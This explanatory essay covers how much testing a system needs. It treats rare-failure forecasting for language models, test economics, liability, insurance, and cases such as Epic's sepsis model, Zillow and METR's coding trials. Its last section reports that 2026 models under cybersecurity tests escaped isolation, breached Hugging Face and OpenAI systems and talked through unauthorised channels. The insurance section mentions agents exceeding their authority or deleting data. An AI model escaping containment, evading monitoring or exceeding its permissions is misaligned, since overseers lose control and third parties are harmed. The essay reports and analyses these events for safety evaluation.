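*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes an attempt to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A model's replies vary, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. This gives each query a continuous score instead of a pass or fail, much like recording how far a missile missed.

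The method extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. It relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that is also used to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The method converts each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the most failure-prone queries, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

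Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line gives the worst query in a hundred a failure probability *p* of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in a thousand 1 in 1,000. Between the two, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The straight line implies that it will fall by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, to 5.18 and then 3.89. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore have a failure probability of about 1 in 180, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 50. One reply to each of the original 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure.

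Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that another model wrote to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, were too low 72 percent of the time.

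The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these larger errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Even so, a developer could not safely treat a single forecast as precise.

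Forecasting was also easier in the experiments than it would be for a real release. Most experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because repeated sampling took a lot of computation. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the experiments did not test the forecasts against users who change their behaviour or attackers who learn from refusals. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has tested whether the straight line continues that far.

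### Successors in 2026

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. For example, if the altered model gives a certain harmful reply 2 percent of the time and the original gives it 0.002 percent of the time, each such reply from the altered model counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The reply should appear about ten times in 500 samples, which gives an estimate of 10 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 0.002 percent. Sampling the original model directly would take about 50,000 replies to see it once.

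Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed how misleading one reply per query can be. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it replied once to each. After 10,000 replies to each, it had complied at least once with 74 percent of them.

Small changes in wording mattered even more. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. The riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19 percent. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will reply harmfully when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

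The researchers then used 30 percent of the rewordings to forecast the worst cases in the rest, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests, which would make the forecast easier. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, and they tested it only on fairly small models in single exchanges.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, using only a model's replies. For example, the method might find the level of severity that one-tenth of random prompts exceed, generate variations on the prompts that exceed it, and find the level that one-tenth of the variations exceed. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, without waiting for it to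 occur by chance. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations, but only to extremely long and repetitive replies. They warn that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment, because an algorithm assembles the prompts from fragments of text.

A model's failures cluster on certain kinds of input. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns where these clusters are, samples them heavily and corrects for the oversampling. "Five nines" means 99.999 percent reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the paper's precise results are for models that fail about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 trials. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the model so that a fixed forecasting method predicts its worst risk scores more accurately.

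All these methods get more information from each sample than the rule of three does, but they need an extra assumption, such as that a straight-line trend continues beyond the data or that test prompts resemble real ones. They are most useful for finding the queries that need attention and for comparing models. A developer who wants to claim that a harmful behaviour will occur less than once in a billion uses still has to defend the assumption, and can't do so by collecting more samples of the same kind.

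### What the 2019 review found

In 1994, US military testers and analysts held a three-day symposium called "How Much Testing Is Enough?" Wojton and colleagues reviewed the progress since then and concluded that no single approach can answer the question. They found substantial progress in three of the symposium's nine areas: developing statistical methods, using simulation alongside tests, and combining data from different sources. They found minimal progress on making test costs visible, so analysts often could not compare a test's cost with its benefit.

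Despite better methods and years of detailed guidance, the share of Department of Defense weapons programmes that met their reliability requirements had not yet increased. Cybersecurity test teams seemed to test for "the usual time" instead of working out how long each system needed.

Wojton and colleagues also rated progress on AI and autonomous systems as minimal, because these systems undermine an assumption behind designed experiments. Testers can reasonably interpolate between a generator's results at two loads, but an AI system may base its decisions on something they never thought to vary. For example, a vehicle might learn to recognise the edge of a road by the rise in the ground beside it. It could then pass any number of tests on roads with kerbs or banks and still fail on a road without them.

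The review therefore recommends running exploratory experiments to learn how the system makes its decisions before designing a test of how well it makes them. In 2019, no technique existed for deciding how many exploratory experiments would be enough.

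## How does the cost of failure decide how much to test?

The methods for sizing a test show how many trials a claim needs, but not whether the claim is worth that many trials. A hospital would sensibly spend more on testing its backup generator than its coffee machines, even if both failed equally often. Decision theorists measure what a test is worth by its *value of information*, which is how much better people can expect to do by seeing the result before they decide. If they would make the same decision whatever the result, the test has no value in this sense.

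### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a new system that will bring in $10 million if it works and cost $100 million if it fails. The company puts the chance of failure at 8 percent. Deploying without a test is then worth 0.92 × $10 million − 0.08 × $100 million = $1.2 million on average, slightly better than shelving the system, which is worth $0.

The company could first run a test that catches 80 percent of bad systems but wrongly blocks 10 percent of good ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, the results would be:

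| | Passes, so the company deploys it | Fails, so the company shelves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good systems | 828 | 92 | 920 |
| Bad systems | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The 828 good systems that pass bring in 8,280 and the 16 bad ones cost 1,600, which leaves 6,680, or 6.68 per system tested. The average without the test is 1.2, so the test is worth 6.68 − 1.2 = 5.48 per system, and the company should run it if it costs less than that. Even a perfect test would raise the average only to 9.2, so it would be worth 8.

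The whole gain from testing comes from the 156 systems that fail, because the company would have deployed the 844 that pass even without the test. About 41 percent of the systems that fail are bad, so deploying a failed system would lose about 35 on average.

Now suppose a failure costs only 10. Deploying the system untested is worth 9.2 − 0.8 = 8.4. If it fails the test, it still has a 41 percent chance of being bad. But deploying it is worth 0.59 × 10 − 0.41 × 10, or about 1.8, which is better than shelving it. The company would deploy whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing, even though it is as accurate as before.

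| Cost of a failure | Best choice without the test | Value without the test | Value with the test | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Deploy | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 50 | Deploy | 5.2 | 7.48 | 2.28 |
| 100 | Deploy | 1.2 | 6.68 | 5.48 |
| 300 | Shelve | 0 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| 600 | Shelve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the test becomes less valuable as failure becomes more expensive. At a cost of 600, the losses from the few bad systems that pass would exceed the gains from the good ones, so the company should shelve even a system that has passed. The company needs a better test, and one that caught 99 percent of bad systems without blocking more good ones would be worth 7.8.

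### When someone else bears the loss

Suppose a failure costs society 100, of which the developer pays a tenth and customers or bystanders pay the rest. The first row of the table then applies to the developer, which can rationally skip the test and would deploy even a system that had failed it. The third row applies to society, for which the test is worth 5.48. If the test cost 2, the developer would be willing to pay for it only if it bore at least about 46 percent of the loss.

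The developer may also receive only part of the benefit. If it keeps a tenth of the gain and bears a tenth of the loss, it will want to deploy the same systems as society does, but the test is worth only 0.548 to it, so it would still refuse to pay 2 for the test.

Software users seem to bear much of the cost of faults. *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study by the research institute RTI for NIST, the US standards agency, estimated that poor testing tools and methods cost the makers and users of design software in the car and aerospace industries $1.84 billion a year. Developers bore $373 million of this, or about a fifth. Across the whole economy, users bore more than half of the cost, according to ThinkAdvisor's *software bugs cost billions annually* (2002).

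These shares could overstate the gap in incentives. If buyers can recognise unreliable software, they will pay less for it, so the developer will bear some of their losses through the lower price. But NIST found that buyers struggled to compare products because the industry lacked standard tests. The price also doesn't reflect losses to people who never bought the software but are harmed when it fails.

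### Liability

The law can move the loss back to the developer. If courts made the developer in the example pay the full 100, the test would be worth as much to the developer as to society.

Full liability works only if the developer can pay. A company with assets of 10 can't lose more than 10, so it stays in the first row. Victims also have to discover the harm, prove what caused it and go to court. NIST listed the limited liability of software vendors among the reasons for poor software quality.

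Liability can also make a developer too cautious. Suppose the developer pays the full 100 for a failure but keeps only 1 of the 10 that a success brings, because most of the benefit goes to users. Even with the test, it would expect to gain 0.83 and lose 1.6, so it would shelve a system worth 6.68 to society.

The liability of AI companies in the United States is still uncertain. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. In a report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Moody's Analytics argues that AI companies may get less protection because their products help create the content. Insurers that specialise in AI told the newspaper that the largest developers are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover against such losses, so their estimates deserve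 some caution.

### Insurance

With insurance, a developer facing a distant risk of a lawsuit can instead pay a premium before deployment. In the example, a fair premium to cover a loss of 100 would be 8 for an untested system and about 1.9 for one that had passed the test. An insured developer with full liability would have the same reason to test as before, even if it could never pay 100 itself.

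But the premium has to depend on the test. If the insurer charged 8 for every system, the test would be worth only about 0.33 to the developer, because the insurer would bear the losses that testing prevents.

Some AI insurers test the technology before they sell a policy. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), the specialist insurer Armilla checks models for vulnerabilities and assesses how the client manages risk. It does not insure medical diagnostics or mental health applications. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base the price of AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit of the technology.

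Many general insurers are trying to avoid the risk instead. Since January 2026, standard forms have let US insurers exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from general liability policies, as Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three such forms, which exclude different combinations of physical harm and claims such as defamation. A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms.

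An insurer that asks permission to exclude more claims may still be paying them. AIG, one of three large insurers that sought wider exclusions, told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" them immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

By contrast, many insurers that cover losses from computer failures and attacks now state that their policies include AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a limit of $5 million might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. The policy might pay nothing if the customer's own AI agent deletes data using valid credentials, because the wording often assumes an intruder. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell small and medium-sized US businesses a separate policy from January 2027 for agents that exceed their authority or produce unsafe results, according to National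 Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

The largest AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

One reason for the shortage is that many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. If all 1,000 customers use one model and claims arise only from a fault that affects them all, it can expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer can plan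 for it only in the first. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

Some in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. This would protect victims, but if taxpayers paid everything above 10 in the example, the developer would again have no reason to test. To avoid this, the government would need to charge for the risk or make the test a condition of the guarantee.

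Insurance therefore gives developers a reason to test for ordinary errors, such as a chatbot misquoting a price. It gives them much less reason to test for failures that would affect thousands of customers at once, even though society would benefit most from those tests.

### Delay and irreversibility

A test takes time as well as money. Suppose the system in the example would earn its 10 evenly over 20 months, so each month of testing loses 0.5 if the system works. At a failure cost of 100, the test is worth waiting for if it takes less than about 13 months. At a failure cost of 50, the limit is between five and six months.

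So far, shelving the system has been given a value of 0, which assumes that nobody needs it. But a hospital with no backup power is in danger every day that its new generator goes unused. Suppose that doing without the generator means a loss of 40. Deploying one that has failed the test loses about 35 on average, which is less harmful. The hospital would therefore deploy the generator whatever the result, so the test is again worth nothing. A hospital whose old generator still works can be much stricter about what it deploys.

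Waiting is more attractive when people can't undo a deployment. NIST, drawing on the economists Dixit and Pindyck, describes the purchase of design software as an investment that is largely irreversible but can usually be postponed. A manufacturer can't recover what it spends on installation and training, and its designs may not transfer to another program. If it waits, it can learn more about the software, but it gives up the benefits in the meantime. Buyers may also wait for early adopters to find the faults, which doesn't work if everyone waits.

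If the company can withdraw a faulty system early enough to limit the loss to 10, the first row of the table applies again, and the company can learn from use instead of testing first. Staged releases rely on this, but it works only if the fault becomes apparent before the harm spreads. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, since a product may miss its market and a patient may die before a treatment arrives.

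### Do late repairs cost more?

Engineers usually repair a system that fails a test instead of abandoning it, which makes testing more valuable than the example suggests. Many software engineers also believe that a fault costs far more to fix the later they find it. If so, early tests would save more than they cost even when a failure does little damage.

In a survey for a NIST study, a coding error took two hours to fix during coding, four during integration and ten after release. This fivefold increase comes from four interviews at three companies. The study also includes a table in which a design error costs 30 times as much to fix after release as it does at the start, but the table is labelled "Example Only".

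The study is better known for its estimate that inadequate testing tools and methods cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year, including users' losses as well as repairs. RTI estimated $5.85 billion for two groups of industries and extrapolated to the rest of the economy by number of employees. The $59.5 billion estimate also assumes that developers could find every error immediately. Improvements that industry experts considered feasible would save $22.2 billion.

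Older studies found much steeper increases. NIST cites a 1976 study by Barry Boehm in which the cost of fixing a defect rose 75-fold between the requirements stage and installation, and a 1995 study in which it rose by a factor of at least 470 once the software was in use. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of the effect to Boehm's 1981 textbook or related works. One influential table listed nine sources, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

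Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 to see whether errors took longer to fix when they were found later. The median coding error took 10 minutes to fix if programmers found it in a code review, 13 minutes in system testing and 16 minutes in acceptance testing with users. The time to fix requirements errors rose from 13 minutes to 33 in integration testing, but the times varied so much that this increase was not statistically significant. The rise was significant for only one group of errors, whose fix times increased threefold.

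The data stop before delivery, so they don't include the cost of repairing software that thousands of customers have installed. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found 40-fold or 100-fold increases in repair costs before delivery, which should also have appeared in their own data.

The projects were also unusual. The typical team had six people and worked for about two months, and Boehm had found a flatter curve for small projects. All the teams used a method developed by the institute that employed two of the four researchers. The method emphasises early reviews, which may have removed the errors that would have been hardest to fix later.

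The study is good evidence against a universal law, but on a large project, repair costs could still rise steeply the later an error is found. In any case, a repair can cost far less than a failure. At NIST's figure of $67.60 an hour for a tester, the eight extra hours needed to fix a coding error after release cost about $540. A company that tests only to save on repairs will test too little if an error can also stop a bank's payments.

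### Where the numbers come from

Organisations rarely have the figures needed for the calculation. Wojton and colleagues found that US defence testers could not total the costs or the benefits of their work. For one air-launched decoy, the cost of operational testing was $10 million in the test plan, $36.2 million according to the programme office, and $54.8 million once analysts included all the direct support. The benefits were usually qualitative, such as discovering a problem that would have made a weapon less effective, and nobody had put a price on them.

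Testers can still use the idea without a full calculation. Pentagon guidance in the early 2010s encouraged planners to ask how much an extra run would tell them and how that would help someone decide, instead of just arguing over whether to add it. Wojton and colleagues found that some programmes changed their plans after early tests and others did not. A test was worthless only if no plausible result would have changed the plan. Most systems in the example pass, so an unchanged plan doesn't prove that a test was worthless.

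The main limit of the method is that people often assume the probabilities and losses they put into it. The 8 percent in the example is invented, and in a real company it might be little more than a manager's guess. With a 2 percent chance of failure, the test would be worth only 0.62, so a manager who wants to skip it can justify doing so by choosing a lower probability.

The company can check how wrong its guess about the chance of failure would have to be to change the decision. If the test costs 2, it is worth buying whenever that chance is between about 3.7 and 24 percent, so the company doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 6 percent or 12. Someone who wants to skip the test because the chance is below 3.7 percent should have evidence for that. By the rule of three, about 80 comparable systems without a single failure would be enough, but the developer of a new kind of system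 may have no comparable systems.

The test's accuracy may also be an assumption. If the test caught only 30 percent of bad systems, it would be worth 1.48, less than it costs. To measure the true rate, the company would have to run the test on systems it already knew were bad. Perkin-Elmer's main test of the Hubble mirror would have failed that check, because a mirror with exactly the wrong shape was bound to pass.

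## What happened when AI systems were used on assumed performance?

A company that calculates the value of a test accepts that its system might fail. But Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who sell, regulate and even criticise AI often take for granted that it works. They call this the *functionality assumption*.

People who sincerely try to prevent harm may still assume that a system works. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether it selects protected groups at a rate at least 80 percent of that for other applicants. They rarely check whether it can identify good employees, so software that chose applicants at random would pass.

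To show how often the assumption fails, Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 incidents that journalists had helped to compile. They picked out 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four classes:

| Class | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Tasks that no system could do, in principle or with the data that exist | Software that claimed to detect criminality from a person's face |
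| Engineering failures | Bad design, bad implementation, missing safety features | Idaho set disability benefits with a formula built after discarding two-thirds of its records as faulty |
| Post-deployment failures | Changed conditions, attackers, unexpected uses | Las Vegas police used unsuitable images in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | False or exaggerated claims | A start-up sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

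A test of the finished product would catch only some of these problems, and no amount of testing would make the criminality detector work. The police software might have passed any test that used good photographs, so only an operational test, with real officers and the pictures they had, would have revealed its problem.

Michigan's MIDAS algorithm wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit cases as fraud. One of the accused had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

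### The Epic sepsis model

Raji and colleagues counted the Epic Sepsis Model among the engineering failures because its developer may have tested it too little before selling it. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. The model calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems, which released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

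Researchers usually judge such a model by its *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

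The model raised an alert in 6,971 of these hospitalisations. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, so at most 843 of its alerts, or 12 percent, were correct. Doctors had already treated most of the correctly flagged patients in time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic's figure came from a real test, but on a different task from the one hospitals bought the model for. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, which is of no use to those doctors. The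 Michigan team removed the scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold for alerts, that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have helped the 183 patients. The first objection is weak, because the threshold was within Epic's recommended range and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing even more cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The argument about tuning is better, because the model's performance varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level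 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers have found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic claimed. Michigan's result was therefore no better than Epic's for predicting how the model would perform at another hospital.

In 2022 Epic released a revised model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. Epic's internal tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported the developer's claim. The old model, which ran silently in the background, scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

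All four health systems had adjusted the model beforehand, so the result doesn't show how well it works without adjustment. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. However, sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the model was introduced.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old model. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, too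 early for the model to give a reliable score.

In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. A hospital can check either version against its own records, as Michigan did. The test is worth paying for because the result could easily change the hospital's decision. Neither study measured how the model affected deaths, so it is unknown how much the first version harmed patients.

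### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, bought homes directly from their owners through a programme called Zillow Offers and then resold them. The price it could afford to offer for a home depended on the resale price it expected. The company assumed it could forecast resale prices well enough to trade thousands of homes at a time.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying programme. Zillow reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and it predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy (Zillow Group, 2021). The programme lost $421 million before tax in the third quarter (Blake, 2021).

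The forecasting error averaged about $31,000 per home when the $304 million is spread over the homes Zillow bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the company was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the error was around 8 percent of the price. A valuation 8 percent too high might matter little to a homeowner, but it can wipe out the whole profit of a company that resells homes in bulk.

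A company can also lose money using a pricing model that is accurate on average. Suppose ten identical homes are worth $400,000 each, and the model's estimate is $380,000 for five of them and $420,000 for the other five. Its average error is zero. But if the company offers these amounts and owners accept only offers at or above their home's value, it buys the five overvalued homes and loses $20,000 on each. Past sales can show how accurate the estimates are across all homes, but the company needs to know their accuracy for the homes whose owners accept. Zillow's published figures don't show how much of its loss arose this way.

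Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". Prices were behaving strangely in the second year of the pandemic, and a forecasting method that had worked in a calmer market could easily have failed. Zillow also lacked the capacity to resell homes as fast as it had planned, as its results confirm, and had paused new offers in October, citing a shortage of labour. The company added, in an explanation quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that the programme would become consistently profitable only at a scale that required too much capital. Managers also chose how quickly to buy. If Zillow had bought a tenth as many homes while it checked its forecasts against resale prices, the same percentage error would have cost it about $30 million.

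Zillow cut a quarter of its workforce. Blake put this at about 1,605 jobs, using the headcount from June. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives a figure of roughly 8,000 employees for the end of September, which would make it about 2,000 jobs.

### Coding tools in 2025 and 2026

Zillow could see its mistake in its accounts within months, because every resale produced a price to compare with the forecast. But programmers who use AI never find out how long the same task would have taken them without it.

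*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, a research institute that measures what AI models can do. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then chose at random, with even odds, whether to allow AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

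| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

For a task that would take an hour without AI, the programmers expected to need about 46 minutes with it. They needed about 71, and afterwards they believed they had needed 48.

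The developers had a fair idea of which tasks were hard, but they misjudged the tool. The correlation between the time they forecast for a task and the time it took was about 0.6, with or without AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the results and review them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

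The size of the slowdown is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent, and the trial covered only 16 people, who knew their projects unusually well. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of the speed-up a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

People had some reason to expect a gain, because earlier experiments had found one. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, programmers who used it built a simple web server 56 percent faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unrepresentative and that the tool's training data probably contained many similar programs. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that the participants underestimated their gain, guessing it was about 35 percent.

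Lobentanzer's review nevertheless concludes that expectations systematically exceed results. Its medical examples fit this better. In one study, 86.5 percent of 252 physicians who used note-drafting software thought they were spending less time on documentation, but the savings they perceived had no overall link to the changes in their measured time. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot saved an average of five minutes per patient. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, DAX had no significant effect on the time physicians spent in their notes, while a competing tool, Nabla, cut it by 9.5 percent. The physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits. Even so, the Copilot result shows that people can misjudge a tool in either direction, so nobody can correct a self-estimate by subtracting a standard amount.

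METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new programmers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

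The true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one never finished a task that was assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore tended to lose the people and tasks for which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken.

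METR now believes that AI speeds up experienced programmers, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The 19 percent slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools and programmers who knew their code well, so using it to judge current tools means relying on an old test of a different system.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but it again relies on their own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the increase in the *value* of their work were lower, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for many jobs that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more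 questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Containment during tests

Raji and colleagues dismissed the fear of humans losing control of an AI system as "extremely premature", because the fear presumed that the system worked at all. By 2026 developers had models that worked well enough to make losing control a practical problem. When a developer tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, it tries to isolate the model from the internet, and the test is safe only if the developer is right that the model can't get out. People easily leave negative claims like this one untested.

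OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed in 2026 that models under test had reached outside systems. OpenAI's case shows how long a company can keep believing that its controls work despite evidence against it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also communicated with each other through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, so the company was wrong about the barriers between the models as well as the barrier around them.

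OpenAI had evidence that its isolation was failing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. Assumption-based planning calls such signs signposts, but nobody had tied them to a decision to stop.

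The models were also running with reduced safeguards, as a test of dangerous abilities may require. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI was monitoring its models less closely in the tests than in its products, even though it had loosened the models' restrictions for the tests. Monitoring them less closely makes sense only if the isolation is certain to hold.

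OpenAI has promised tighter limits on network access, more confinement for running models, regular automated security tests, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It also plans to change how it trains models, because it regards the breach as a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security. The security tests matter most for assumed performance, because they could let the company check its containment instead of assuming that it works. But a barrier that has held against one model may not hold against a more capable one, so the company would have to repeat the tests for each new model. It would also need a way to respond quickly when a test fails, which it lacked in the spring.

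Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the models' behaviour, and they published 91 pages. But OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) notes. The public account of the earlier warnings, and of why nobody at OpenAI acted on them, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

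### What the cases have in common

In each case, people applied a belief that had some support in one setting to another where nobody had checked it. Hospitals applied an accuracy figure that Epic had obtained with its own definition of sepsis to patients whom doctors had not yet diagnosed. Programmers and experts had seen AI do well on short, self-contained tasks and expected the same in projects with a million lines of code. Zillow probably relied on forecasts that suited a steadier market, and OpenAI probably relied on isolation that had seemed adequate for weaker models, though neither company has published enough to confirm this. Ariane 5's engineers made the same mistake when they reused a unit that had worked on Ariane 4.

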